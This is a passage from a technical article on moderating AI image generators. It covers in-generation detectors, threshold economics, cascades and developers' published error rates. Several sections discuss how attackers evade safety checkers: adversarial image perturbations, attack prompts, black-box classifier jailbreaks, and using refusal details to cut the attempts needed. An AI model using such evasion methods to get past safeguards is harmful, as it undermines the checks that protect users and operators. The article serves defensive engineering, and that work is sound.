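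Jin and colleagues did not run the same attacks against each filter alone, so their benchmark doesn't show how much the second filter added. They also did not send ordinary requests through the pair. GPT-4o-mini blocked 13.8% of harmless prompts and MultiHeaded blocked 4.2% of harmless images, so if the errors are independent, the pair would refuse about 17% of harmless requests. Most of those refusals would come from the prompt filter. An operator with a good output checker could let the prompt filter block only the most obviously harmful requests, and accept generating some pictures that the checker then stops.

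### One model that reads both

Alternatively, a vision-language moderator can check the prompt and the image together. It can then use the prompt to interpret an ambiguous image, which two separate filters cannot do because one receives only the prompt and the other only the image.

The policy for such a moderator has to cover every combination of safe and unsafe inputs. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) leaves one out. It instructs a model to keep a request only when both the prompt and the image are safe, and to rewrite the prompt only when the image is unsafe. Neither rule covers a harmful prompt that produces a harmless image. An operator might deliver that image but count the request against the user's account.

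Unlike an image-only checker, a joint moderator takes in text that an attacker controls, so a plausible excuse in the prompt might get an unsafe picture approved. The cautious rule is to let the prompt make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. This blocks some legitimate uses, such as nudity for an anatomy lesson. An operator who wants to allow those can rely on something the user cannot type, such as a verified account type.

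### Editing services that react mostly to the text

The pairing matters most in image editing, where the user supplies part of the picture. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing services take the supplied picture into account. They drew 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from UnsafeBench and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral (such as improving the image quality), three asked the system to hide or blur sensitive content, and three asked for something unsafe. Because the instructions were identical, any difference in how the services responded to safe and unsafe images must come from the images.

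The team sent all 5,940 pairs to four systems. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked. The last column covers neutral edits of safe images and requests to hide sensitive content in any image.

| System | Unsafe instruction, any image | Neutral instruction, unsafe image | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT Image 1 mini | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
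| Qwen's hosted editor | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| The open-weight Qwen editor, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the instruction was unsafe, the image made almost no difference. Gemini blocked 86.9% of these requests with safe images and 87.3% with unsafe ones. But the wording could matter a lot. Two unsafe instructions got the same score from OpenAI's text moderation, yet the GPT system refused one every time and allowed the other in a third of cases. The team suspects particular keywords trigger the refusals.

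Sexual content was the exception. The GPT system allowed 60.4% of all edit requests on the safe images in that category and 14.8% on the unsafe ones. For hateful content, it allowed 65.9% on the safe images and slightly more, 68.1%, on the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the maturity of classifiers for sexual content.

A neutral edit leaves the unsafe content in place, so an output checker with the same policy as the benchmark should have stopped most of the results. It did not, which suggests that these services' image checks covered little beyond sexual content when the team tested them. However, the benchmark's 11 categories are wider than some providers' rules. By the team's reading, Google's policy does not address political images, so allowing many of them did not violate it. It is also debatable whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph.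 Yang and colleagues measured only whether a system accepted a request and did not judge the pictures it returned. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since these two.

The services also refused about a fifth of the requests to hide or blur sensitive content in unsafe images. A system that judged the instruction and picture together could accept these requests, then check whether the result is safer. On 200 everyday photographs, false refusals of harmless edits fell to 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT, so the 14.0% and 11.5% in the table mainly reflect images on sensitive subjects.

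### What the half-finished image contains

A generator that works by denoising produces evidence at every step. At step $t$ it holds a noisy latent $z_t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon_t$ in it. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formula for the estimated clean latent, the generator's current guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

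The formula also explains why early guesses are poor. It multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, near the start, and falls to 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, which mixes picture and noise in a straight line, $z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)z_0 + \sigma n$. The network predicts the direction from picture to noise, $v = n - z_0$, so the estimate is simply

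$$\hat z_0 = z_\sigma - \sigma v$$

*InGuard* classifies the decoded estimate of the final image because that estimate becomes recognisable well before the latent does. In its tests with the fast generator Z-Image-Turbo, the estimate already showed a recognisable scene at steps 2 and 3, while the latent still looked like noise.

The predicted noise also contains information about the image's content, because a network has to identify what is in a picture to separate it from the noise. Liu, Zhang and Long illustrated how early content can appear by giving Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody scene in the first step only and a prompt for a dog on the grass in every later step. The final picture still contained blood. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but it fits the common observation that the early steps set an image's layout.

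Ordinary checkers fail on half-finished images. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing checkers on rough reconstructions from step 20 of 50. Falconsai, a small image classifier, flagged every image, safe or unsafe, from all nine generators tested. LlavaGuard caught none of the unsafe images from two of the generators, PixArt and Flux2. These checkers were trained on finished images, which have nothing like this much noise. Three systems address the problem in different ways.

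### IGD

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces In-Generation Detection (IGD), which feeds the predicted noise at step 5 of 50 into a small five-layer network that returns "safe" or "unsafe". With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached 91.0% accuracy on ordinary prompts and 93.9% on prompts from five automated attacks, although its training set contained no attack prompts. According to the developers, an attack changes how the prompt looks to a text filter, but the generator still works toward the same image. They plotted the prompt embeddings and the predicted noise for ordinary and disguised sexual prompts, and found that the embeddings formed separate groups while the predicted noise overlapped.

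These results are weaker because IGD's developers labeled every prompt from I2P unsafe and every caption from a collection of everyday photographs safe, without looking at the pictures. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, 36.3% of its prompts were harmless or irrelevant to image safety. Only about a third of the images that Liu, Zhang and Long made from I2P were unsafe. IGD flagged about 90% of the I2P prompts, so it must have flagged many that would have led to harmless pictures.

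The classifier may have learned to tell I2P prompts, which come from users of an image gallery, from the captions, which are plain descriptions of photographs. Its accuracy was 91.0% at step 5, fell to 80.8% at step 15 and climbed back to 90.3% at step 50. This also suggests that it learned the difference in source, because accuracy should rise more steadily if the classifier relied on unsafe content taking shape. Testing IGD on harmless prompts written in the style of the gallery would show whether it did.

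Even on its own test, IGD would be hard to use alone, because a threshold set to catch 95% of the I2P prompts would also have blocked 26.1% of the harmless captions.

### Wukong

Wukong reads the generator's internal features at step 10 of 50. Its design relies on cross-attention, the part of the network that links regions of the picture to words in the prompt. At each position, the network compares the picture's features with every word and gives high scores to the words that belong there. Wukong reuses this mechanism with a different list of words. It replaces the user's prompt with seven fixed concepts, such as "Violence" and "Sexual", and computes

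$$F = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ represents the seven concepts, $K$ and $V$ represent the picture's features, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. Each row of $F$ collects the features from the regions that match one concept. A small network turns the rows into seven probabilities, and the system stops generation if any of them exceeds a threshold.

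Wukong's developers trained it on labels for the pictures, which makes their evidence stronger than IGD's. GPT-4o-mini labelled 76,400 images from 7,640 prompts, with help from OpenAI's moderation model, and people checked about a tenth of them. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each row compares Wukong with the best of seven filters that check only the prompt.

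| Test set | Best prompt filter | Wukong |
|---|---|---|
| Its own prompts, held out | 0.783 | 0.955 |
| I2P | 0.818 | 0.877 |
| CoPro, prompts written by a language model | 0.838 | 0.936 |
| MMA-Diffusion attack | 0.651 | 0.834 |
| SneakyPrompt attack | 0.579 | 0.879 |
| Ring-A-Bell attack | 0.593 | 0.918 |

A prompt filter gives the same answer whatever the starting noise, so it was bound to do worse than Wukong on labels that depend on the noise. Comparing Wukong with a checker that screens the finished image would be more useful. Liu, Zhang and Long describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they left those filters out of the test because of the computation they require.

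Wukong also scored above 0.7 at the first step, when almost none of the picture exists. Part of its signal must therefore come from the prompt, which the generator has already mixed into its features. This means Wukong partly checks the prompt along with the picture, so an attack on the prompt could affect it more than it would affect a checker that receives only the picture.

Wukong depends on the U-Net, the type of network in older Stable Diffusion models, and its developers leave newer transformer-based generators to future work. IGD's tests likewise cover only Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1.

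### FlowGuard

FlowGuard attempts to cover many generators with one detector. Latents from different generators have different shapes and meanings, so a classifier trained on one generator's latents cannot classify another's. FlowGuard first converts each latent into a small ordinary picture, which a shared classifier then checks.

Running the generator's full decoder at every check would be slow, so the developers replace it with a linear map:

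$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b$$

They fit $W$ and $b$ for each generator to match the real decoder's output. The smallest of these decoders has 12 parameters, just enough to turn four latent values into three colour values at each position. About 100 latent-image pairs were enough to fit a usable decoder, though the main experiments used 2,000 per generator. The decoded pictures measure 128 by 128 pixels instead of 1,024 by 1,024, and they have blurred details and wrong colours, but people and objects remain recognisable.

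A low-pass filter then removes fine detail, where noise dominates, and keeps the slower variations across the picture. Finally, the classifier learns in four stages, starting with steps 30 to 49, when the picture is nearly clean, and ending with steps 20 to 30. A small extra penalty discourages changes in its output between steps of the same image. The full version's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.95 as the noise cleared, while a version trained without stages peaked at 0.78 at steps 20 to 25 and dropped to 0.67 at step 49.

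To add a new generator, an operator fits a new linear decoder on unlabelled images and keeps the classifier as it is. The developers trained the classifier on five generators and held back four. These are the results at step 20, against human labels:

| Generator | In the training set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 0.849 | 0.935 | 0.890 |
| Flux1 | Yes | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.897 |
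| Flux2 | Yes | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.859 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 0.917 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| SDXL | No | 0.830 | 0.660 | 0.735 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 0.887 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Z-Image | No | 0.899 | 0.848 | 0.873 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 0.855 | 0.650 | 0.739 |

FlowGuard worked about as well on two of the four new generators as on the old ones, but it missed about a third of the unsafe images from the other two, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An operator cannot tell in advance how well it will work on a new generator, so each one needs its own labelled test.

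FlowGuard also raises more false alarms than you would expect from its F1 scores. On Qwen-Image, it caught 432 of 496 unsafe images, but its precision of 0.887 means it also flagged about 55 of the 200 harmless ones, or 28%. The same calculation gives about 8% for Stable Diffusion 3. The developers drew their prompts from a toxicity collection, so ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false alarms, but nobody has measured how many.

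FlowGuard's reported F1 gain of more than 30% over existing methods comes from a comparison with Falconsai, LlavaGuard and a general vision-language model, none of which the team retrained on noisy images. The comparison shows that a checker needs such training, but it doesn't show that FlowGuard's design is better than an ordinary checker with the same training.

The team reports that the linear decoder cut decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, and peak memory from about 3,100 MiB to under 500 for a single image. With 50 images at once, the full decoder needed more than 28,000 MiB, while the linear one still needed less than 500. The memory saving matters to an operator who runs several generators on one machine. The time saving may be smaller elsewhere, since Liu, Zhang and Long measured a full decode at 0.457 seconds with SDXL on a less powerful graphics processor.

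### Latent probes and the attack tests

Two other designs skip the decoding. Many generators run twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, to strengthen the prompt's influence. The classifier in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) applies a single linear layer to simple statistics of both runs. Han and Lee's latent safety probe is a small network that takes the estimated clean latent and the step number. They trained it to reproduce the combined score of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service on the decoded picture, so it probably shares those tools' blind spots.

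The probe is the only one of these systems with a published test against attacks aimed at the detector itself:

| System | Input | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise, step 5 | Prompts from five attacks on other filters |
| Wukong | U-Net features, step 10 | Prompts from three attacks on other filters |
| FlowGuard | Rough picture, tested at step 20 | None |
| Han and Lee's probe | Estimated clean latent, several steps | Optimised changes to the latent, designed against the probe |

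In Han and Lee's test, the attacker altered the latent during generation. The probe missed 4% of unsafe cases without an attack, 9% when the attacker only tried to make the final image more unsafe, 13% when the attacker also tried to lower the probe's score, and 17% when the attacker targeted the whole defence. A user of a hosted service cannot alter the latent, so these figures do not predict how the probe would do against prompts written to fool it. IGD and Wukong were tested on a more realistic kind of input, but the attackers did not know that the detector existed. No one has tested these systems against an attacker who must get past the prompt filter, the in-generation check and the output checker at once, which is a harder task.

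### When to stop early and when to check again

An in-generation check costs something on every request and saves something only on those it stops. If it takes time $c$ per request, stops a share $q$ of them, and saves time $S$ on each, it reduces the total computation when

$$q\,S > c$$

Liu, Zhang and Long report how long each part of their pipeline takes on one graphics processor. The classifier takes 0.124 seconds, each denoising step about 0.14 and the decoder 0.457. Stopping at step 10 instead of finishing all 50 saves about 6.1 seconds, so the check saves computing time overall when it stops more than 2% of requests. If it stops only 1%, it adds twice as much computation as it saves. The check would therefore reduce computing time for a service under heavy abuse but increase it for one whose users rarely ask for anything unsafe.

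The developers say that blocking a request is more than five times faster than generating and then checking the picture, at 1.9 seconds compared with over 10. But their own component times add up to only 7.9 seconds for a full picture before any image checker runs, so about four times is a safer estimate. The saving is smaller for generators that need only a few steps. *InGuard* reports its benefit in denoising steps and does not claim a measured reduction in total delay.

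A system that stops generation early or steers the generator away from unsafe content still needs an output checker. FlowGuard missed a third of the unsafe SDXL images at step 20, and a 128-pixel picture cannot show small symbols or lettering. Han and Lee built their probe for steering. On I2P prompts, it reduced the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 41% to 21%.

An operator who keeps the output checker should also set the early check to stop only the clearest cases, even if it then misses many others. If the early check misses an unsafe image, the output checker may still stop it, and only computing time is lost. If the early check wrongly stops a harmless request, no later stage can correct the mistake. This matters more when checking at several steps. FlowGuard stops generation if the score at any of the chosen steps exceeds the threshold, so false alarms can build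 up across steps. The published results cover one step at a time, so they do not measure this effect.

Not every service can use these checks. A platform that screens uploads has no denoising steps to inspect, and a generator that does not work by denoising would need a different kind of probe. An operator who buys pictures from another company's hosted generator usually receives only the finished image, so the prompt is the only earlier evidence available.

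## Setting thresholds: wrongly blocked images, delay and cost

An early check that stops only the clearest cases needs a high threshold, and the output checker that follows needs a lower one. An operator can change either threshold in seconds without retraining, but each change applies to every image, harmless or unsafe.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Most checkers give each image a score that is higher the more likely the image seems to be unsafe. For a threshold $t$, let $m(t)$ be the miss rate, the share of unsafe images that score below it, and $a(t)$ the false alarm rate, the share of harmless images that score above it. The operator runs the checker on the labelled baseline set, computes both rates at every threshold and plots one against the other. Changing the threshold only moves the checker to another point on this curve, and a better checker has a curve closer to zero on both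 axes.

Picking the point takes two more numbers. One is $\pi$, the share of the service's images that are unsafe. The other is how much worse it is to miss an unsafe image than to block a harmless one. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a wrongly blocked image costs $c_a$, the average cost per image is

$$\pi\,c_m\,m(t) + (1-\pi)\,c_a\,a(t)$$

Lowering the threshold a little pays off only while

$$\frac{\text{fall in } m}{\text{rise in } a} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_m}$$

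If 1% of images are unsafe, safe images outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1. When a miss and a wrongly blocked image are considered equally bad, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it lowers the miss rate by at least 99 points, which almost never happens. A drop of about one point is enough only when the operator considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a wrongly blocked image.

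The same reasoning works for a single image. If the image has probability $p$ of being unsafe, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_a$ and allowing it $p\,c_m$, so the operator should block when

$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_a+c_m}$$

If missing an unsafe image is a hundred times as bad as blocking a safe one, the checker should block any image with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 9.1%.

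A checker's score is usually not this probability, because developers fit scores on sets with far more unsafe images than a service produces. If $\pi_0$ is the unsafe share in the developer's set and $s$ is a score that was accurate there, Bayes' rule gives the odds on the service:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If a checker is fitted on a set that is half unsafe but only 1% of the images it screens are unsafe, the odds implied by its score must be divided by 99. A score of 0.9 implies odds of nine to one, so the image has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. An operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrong block should allow it, despite the high score.

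An operator can only tune a threshold if the moderator's scores are spread out. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a moderator that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them changes few verdicts. When he limited false alarms to 1%, that moderator kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard, his label-only model, gave probabilities that differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and by 1.5 after he rescaled them with a single constant. He measured this on conversations with an assistant, so operators should plot any candidate moderator's scores on their own images before relying on a threshold.

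Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of harmless images. With a target of 0.1%, a thousand harmless images produce one false alarm on average, which is far too few to set a threshold. A hundred thousand produce about a hundred, enough to estimate the rate to within 10% or 20% of its true value. To avoid labeling them all, the operator can score a random sample of ordinary traffic and have people check only the images that score above the lowest threshold under consideration.

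### A million images a day

Suppose a platform screens a million images a day and 1% of them are unsafe. It can use LAION's detector alone, or block an image if either that detector or the adversarially trained R-CLIP flags it, the pair that Croce and colleagues tested. Their error rates give these daily totals:

| | LAION's detector | Either one flags the image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless images blocked, out of 990,000 | 17,800 | 103,000 |
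| Unsafe images missed, out of 10,000, if nobody alters them | 40 | 20 |
| Unsafe images missed, if everybody uses the tested attack | 7,200 | 900 |

The false alarm rate rises by only 8.6 points, from 1.8% to 10.4%, but it applies to the 99% of images that are harmless. If 0.1% of images were unsafe instead of 1%, the number of harmless images blocked would hardly change, while the number of unsafe images caught would fall by 90%.

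Whether the pair is worth having depends mostly on how many people attack. Let $q$ be the share of unsafe images that somebody has altered in the tested way. The pair then catches

$$10{,}000\,\big[0.628\,q + 0.002\,(1-q)\big]$$

more unsafe images a day, and blocks about 85,000 more harmless ones whatever $q$ is.

| Share of unsafe images altered | Extra unsafe images caught | Extra harmless images blocked for each one |
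|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 83 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 646 | 130 |
| 100% | 6,280 | 14 |

The last column is also the break-even ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a wrongly blocked picture. An operator who expects one unsafe upload in ten to be an attack should add R-CLIP only if a miss is at least 130 times as bad as a wrongly blocked picture. That may well be true for explicit images on a children's service, but it probably isn't on a general platform.

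A platform cannot know $q$ in advance but can estimate it by running R-CLIP for a while without blocking anything and having people label a sample of the images that only R-CLIP flags. For a hosted generator, $q$ is close to zero because users cannot edit the pixels before the check. These figures are therefore a reason not to add this kind of robustness to a generator's output check, at least at the thresholds the team used.

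### Who gets blocked

A single false alarm rate is an average over very different kinds of picture. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the harmless images and has a false alarm rate $a_g$, the overall rate is

$$a = \sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

Suppose 95% of harmless images have a false alarm rate of 1%, and the other 5%, say swimwear, classical paintings and medical drawings, have a rate of 20%. The overall rate is only 1.95%, but people who make the second kind have one in five of those pictures refused, and these make up more than half of all wrongly blocked images.

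*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, a 2024 study, provides evidence for this pattern. It tested three classifiers of sexual content on artworks and found bias by gender and by artistic style. The sculptures and paintings in the MONET collection that scored just above one detector's cut-off also fit the pattern.

Filters can also distort what a model learns. OpenAI filtered graphic and explicit pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 generator, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* includes a section on fixing the bias those filters introduced. If an operator used an output checker to clean training data, the images it wrongly blocked would be missing from the next generator's training data, and the effect would be much harder to notice than a refusal.

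For medical and educational images, no single threshold is right for both a medical school and a family platform, so the operator needs a separate one for each service or verified type of account. If the checker wrongly blocks more images of people with certain skin tones or body shapes, adding more harmless pictures of those groups to the training set is a better fix than setting thresholds by appearance. Separate thresholds would require classifying people by how they look, which creates problems of its own.

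To find such gaps, the operator needs a labelled set of harmless images for each group. About 2,300 images per group give an 80% chance of telling a 2% false alarm rate from a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Complaints are a poor substitute because outsiders can't check them. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported asking for six pictures and getting only an error that cited sexual content at the output stage. The developer suspected that developers face stricter moderation than ChatGPT users, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the six pictures were harmless.

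*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, gives more systematic evidence. It contains 4,600 harmless requests that look risky, spread over nine categories. The requests are automatically generated and use wording that tends to trigger refusals, so a system will refuse them far more often than ordinary requests. The benchmark also includes 1,785 truly unsafe prompts, because otherwise a system that refused nothing would get a perfect score. As in the baseline test, the prompt filter has to be off for the results to describe the output checker.

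### What developers publish about both errors

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model, are the main public source of error rates for deployed systems. They report misses far more often than false alarms.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call the evaluation details a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers. The card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on performance by demographic group, precision in live use, and how the company chose the version it launched. Operators need the figure for precision in live use most, and it is the hardest to guess because it depends on how rare such images are.

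The cards for OpenAI's image generators are less complete. In September 2026, OpenAI compared the two Images 2.5 models with Images 2.0 on prompts meant to elicit violations. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of failures among the prompts that the safety system had to stop.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Failures among those it had to stop |
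|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |

None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, so the table doesn't establish that the newer models are safer. The card also gives no rate of wrongly refused requests, even though a system that refused everything would show 0% in the fourth column.

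OpenAI's *System Card* for Images 2.0 (April 2026) is more useful to someone building a checker because it evaluates each safety layer separately. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged each picture ten times. The grader marked 685 pictures as violations, and OpenAI then measured what each layer would have caught. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before drawing, OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough violations.

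| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The checks worked much less well in thinking mode, where they missed one violation in eight. The two modes look equal in the bottom row only because the model generated fewer violating images in thinking mode. Those violations were probably subtler and therefore harder to detect. An operator who changes the generator should therefore measure the curve again, even if the checker stays the same.

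The card also gives a rare measurement of how much the errors of two layers overlap. In standard mode, the image check and the prompt check together missed 3.9% of violations. They would have missed 2.9% if their errors had been independent, so the second layer still provided most of the benefit it would have had in that case.

Figures from different cards are hard to compare. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.87% of prompts in the April card and 1.64% in the September one. The September card doesn't explain the difference, and OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards in between.

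OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reported both error rates for that model's image generation, expressed as how often the system avoided unsafe output and how often it avoided refusing a permitted request. OpenAI measured both with an automated test built from thousands of adversarial conversations that outside testers had written by hand.

| Safeguards switched on | Unsafe output | Permitted requests refused |
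|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe output and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. Ordinary users would see a refusal rate far below 14.4%, since the testers' permitted requests were probably borderline. But the table shows how much wrongful refusals rose for the last 1.6 points of safety, and neither of the 2026 generator cards includes the figures needed to calculate this.

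### Delay and price

An operator can also reduce errors by using a more accurate checker that takes longer and uses more computation. Xu and colleagues timed a range of checkers over 1,000 images. The last column scales their averages up to a million images, checked one at a time.

| Checker | Seconds per image | Hours per million images |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.034 | 9 |
| SafeVision, label only | 0.065 | 18 |
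| LAION's detector | 0.096 | 27 |
| Azure's moderation service | 0.211 | 59 |
| SafeVision, with an explanation | 0.313 | 87 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.417 | 116 |
| LlavaGuard, 34 billion parameters | 2.184 | 607 |
| GPT-4o | 5.011 | 1,392 |

Larger checkers are not always slower. Q16, a small classifier that runs on a CLIP encoder, took 0.562 seconds, nearly six times as long as LAION's detector, which also uses CLIP. SafeVision has 8 billion parameters, yet it was faster than LAION's detector when it returned only a label. Its developers had merged category names into single tokens, and having fewer tokens to write alone cut the model's time by 18%. Asking for an explanation made it almost five times slower.

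OpenAI's fastest image setting takes six seconds. A 0.065-second safety check adds 1% to that wait, while a five-second check by GPT-4o would nearly double it. Video is more demanding to check because the time grows with the number of frames. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes running a clip's output frames and audio transcript through safety models.

Na's July 2026 comparison shows how much written reasoning slows moderation. On one graphics processor, a 3-billion-parameter moderator that writes out its reasoning produced about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds per verdict. ResponseGuard, which has 2 billion parameters and generated no text, took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times faster. An image adds 88 milliseconds. If that applies to both models, ResponseGuard is about 65 times faster on requests with an image.

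ResponseGuard, the faster model, was about as accurate as the reasoning model at judging an assistant's answers, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6. On a set of harmful images, the closest of these tests to checking a generator's output, the reasoning model did better, scoring 70.9 against 65.5. A larger share of ResponseGuard's flags were also false alarms on tests with images, where its precision averaged 67.7%, compared with 81.7% on text. Its recall fell less, from 87.1% on text to 81.9% with images. An operator who used it on generated pictures would probably need a higher threshold than Na's text results suggest.

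GPT-4V cost two cents per image in 2024, so checking a million images would have cost $20,000. Prices change faster than speeds, and that rate is out of date, but checking only a few doubtful images still costs the same fraction of what checking all of them would.

### A cascade and its weak point

A cascade runs a cheap checker on every image and sends only the doubtful ones to an expensive checker. The cheap one needs two thresholds. It blocks images above the upper threshold, allows those below the lower one and passes on the rest. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the times or prices of the two stages and $e$ is the share passed on, the average per image is

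$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

With SafeVision's label-only mode as the cheap stage and 5% of images passed on, Xu and colleagues' timings give these totals for a million images:

| Expensive stage | Hours, checking everything | Hours, as a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 116 | 24 |
| LlavaGuard, 34 billion parameters | 607 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 1,392 | 88 |

At GPT-4V's 2024 price, sending only 5% of images to the expensive stage would have cut that stage's cost from $20,000 a day to $1,000. The total cost can't fall by more than this factor of 20, however cheap the first stage is. With GPT-4o behind SafeVision, the average wait is 0.32 seconds, but 95% of users wait 0.065 seconds and the other 5% wait more than five seconds.

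An invented example shows the effect on errors. Suppose again that 10,000 of the million images are unsafe, and that an expensive checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Unsafe images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap stage blocks | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheap stage allows | 1,000 | 943,000 |
| Cheap stage passes on | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| Expensive stage blocks, out of those | 3,600 | 2,300 |

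The cascade wrongly blocks 3,300 harmless images, whereas the expensive checker alone would block 49,500, because the cheap stage clears most harmless images before they reach the expensive one. The true advantage would be smaller, since the images it passes on are harder to judge than average. But even if the expensive checker wrongly flagged 20% of them, the cascade would wrongly block about 10,200 in total.

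This setup misses 1,400 unsafe images instead of 1,000. The low-compute first stage confidently allowed 1,000 of those 1,400 without passing them on, so a better high-compute checker would not catch them.

Na measured how many errors remain when a checker defers the cases it is least sure about. ResponseGuard made errors on 17.2% of all cases. When it deferred the least certain half, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%. Those confident errors amount to about 2.7% of all cases, or one in six of the original errors. On images alone, the error rate fell from 20.1% to 8.4%, so more confident mistakes would get through.

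Cascades work because ordinary mistakes tend to come with low confidence, but mistakes caused by an attacker can come with high confidence. The attack on LAION's detector moves an unsafe picture's embedding toward those of safe pictures, so the detector may score a successful copy as clearly safe instead of doubtful. If attackers pushed 7,000 of the 10,000 unsafe images below the lower threshold, the cascade would miss at least 7,000, even with a perfect second stage. So the first stage is the part to harden. An operator could use a robust encoder there and set the lower threshold so that the extra images R-CLIP flags go to the second stage instead of being refused. In the daily example, roughly 9% of images would go to the second stage.

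A random audit can estimate how many confident errors the cheap stage makes. The operator sends a random sample of the images that stage allowed, say 1%, to the expensive stage. In the invented example, that is about 9,400 images a day, which adds a fifth to the expensive stage's work. About ten of them are unsafe. The expensive stage would flag nine of those and some 470 harmless ones, so people would have to review around 480 images a day. Nine a day is too few for a precise estimate, but a month of counts would show whether confident errors are rising. Attackers also can't predict which images the audit will pick.

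## Limiting what a hosted service tells an attacker

A user of a hosted generator has no copy of the checker and has to learn about it from the service's replies. They can reword a refused request, send it again and see whether the change helped. The operator cannot hide whether a picture arrived, but can decide what else to reveal, how many attempts to allow and how to respond to people who keep trying.

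### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a checker blocks images that score above 0.5, and an attacker's first two attempts score 0.95 and 0.80. If the service returns scores, the attacker learns that the second attempt came closer. If it returns only a refusal, the two replies look the same. The amount of information in a plain verdict depends on the share of attempts $r$ that the service refuses:

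$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

A service that tells users only whether an image was allowed or refused reveals at most one bit per attempt, and only 0.29 bits on average when it refuses 95% of attempts. A score from 0 to 1, rounded to the nearest tenth, can reveal up to 3.5 bits. It can also show the attacker which changes bring an image closer to passing, even when every attempt is refused.

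Withholding the checker's score doesn't stop a patient attacker. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026) got past two AI companies' text classifiers using only the flagged-or-not verdict, though they needed hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans.

Revealing which layer refused a request can help an attacker even more. Suppose a prompt filter passes one disguised prompt in ten, and an output checker passes one in ten of the resulting images. An attacker who cannot tell the two refusals apart and changes the prompt each time needs about 100 attempts on average. If the reply names the layer, the attacker can keep the first prompt that passes the filter and rerun it until an image passes the checker, which takes about 20 attempts in total.

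Large providers reveal a good deal of this to developers:

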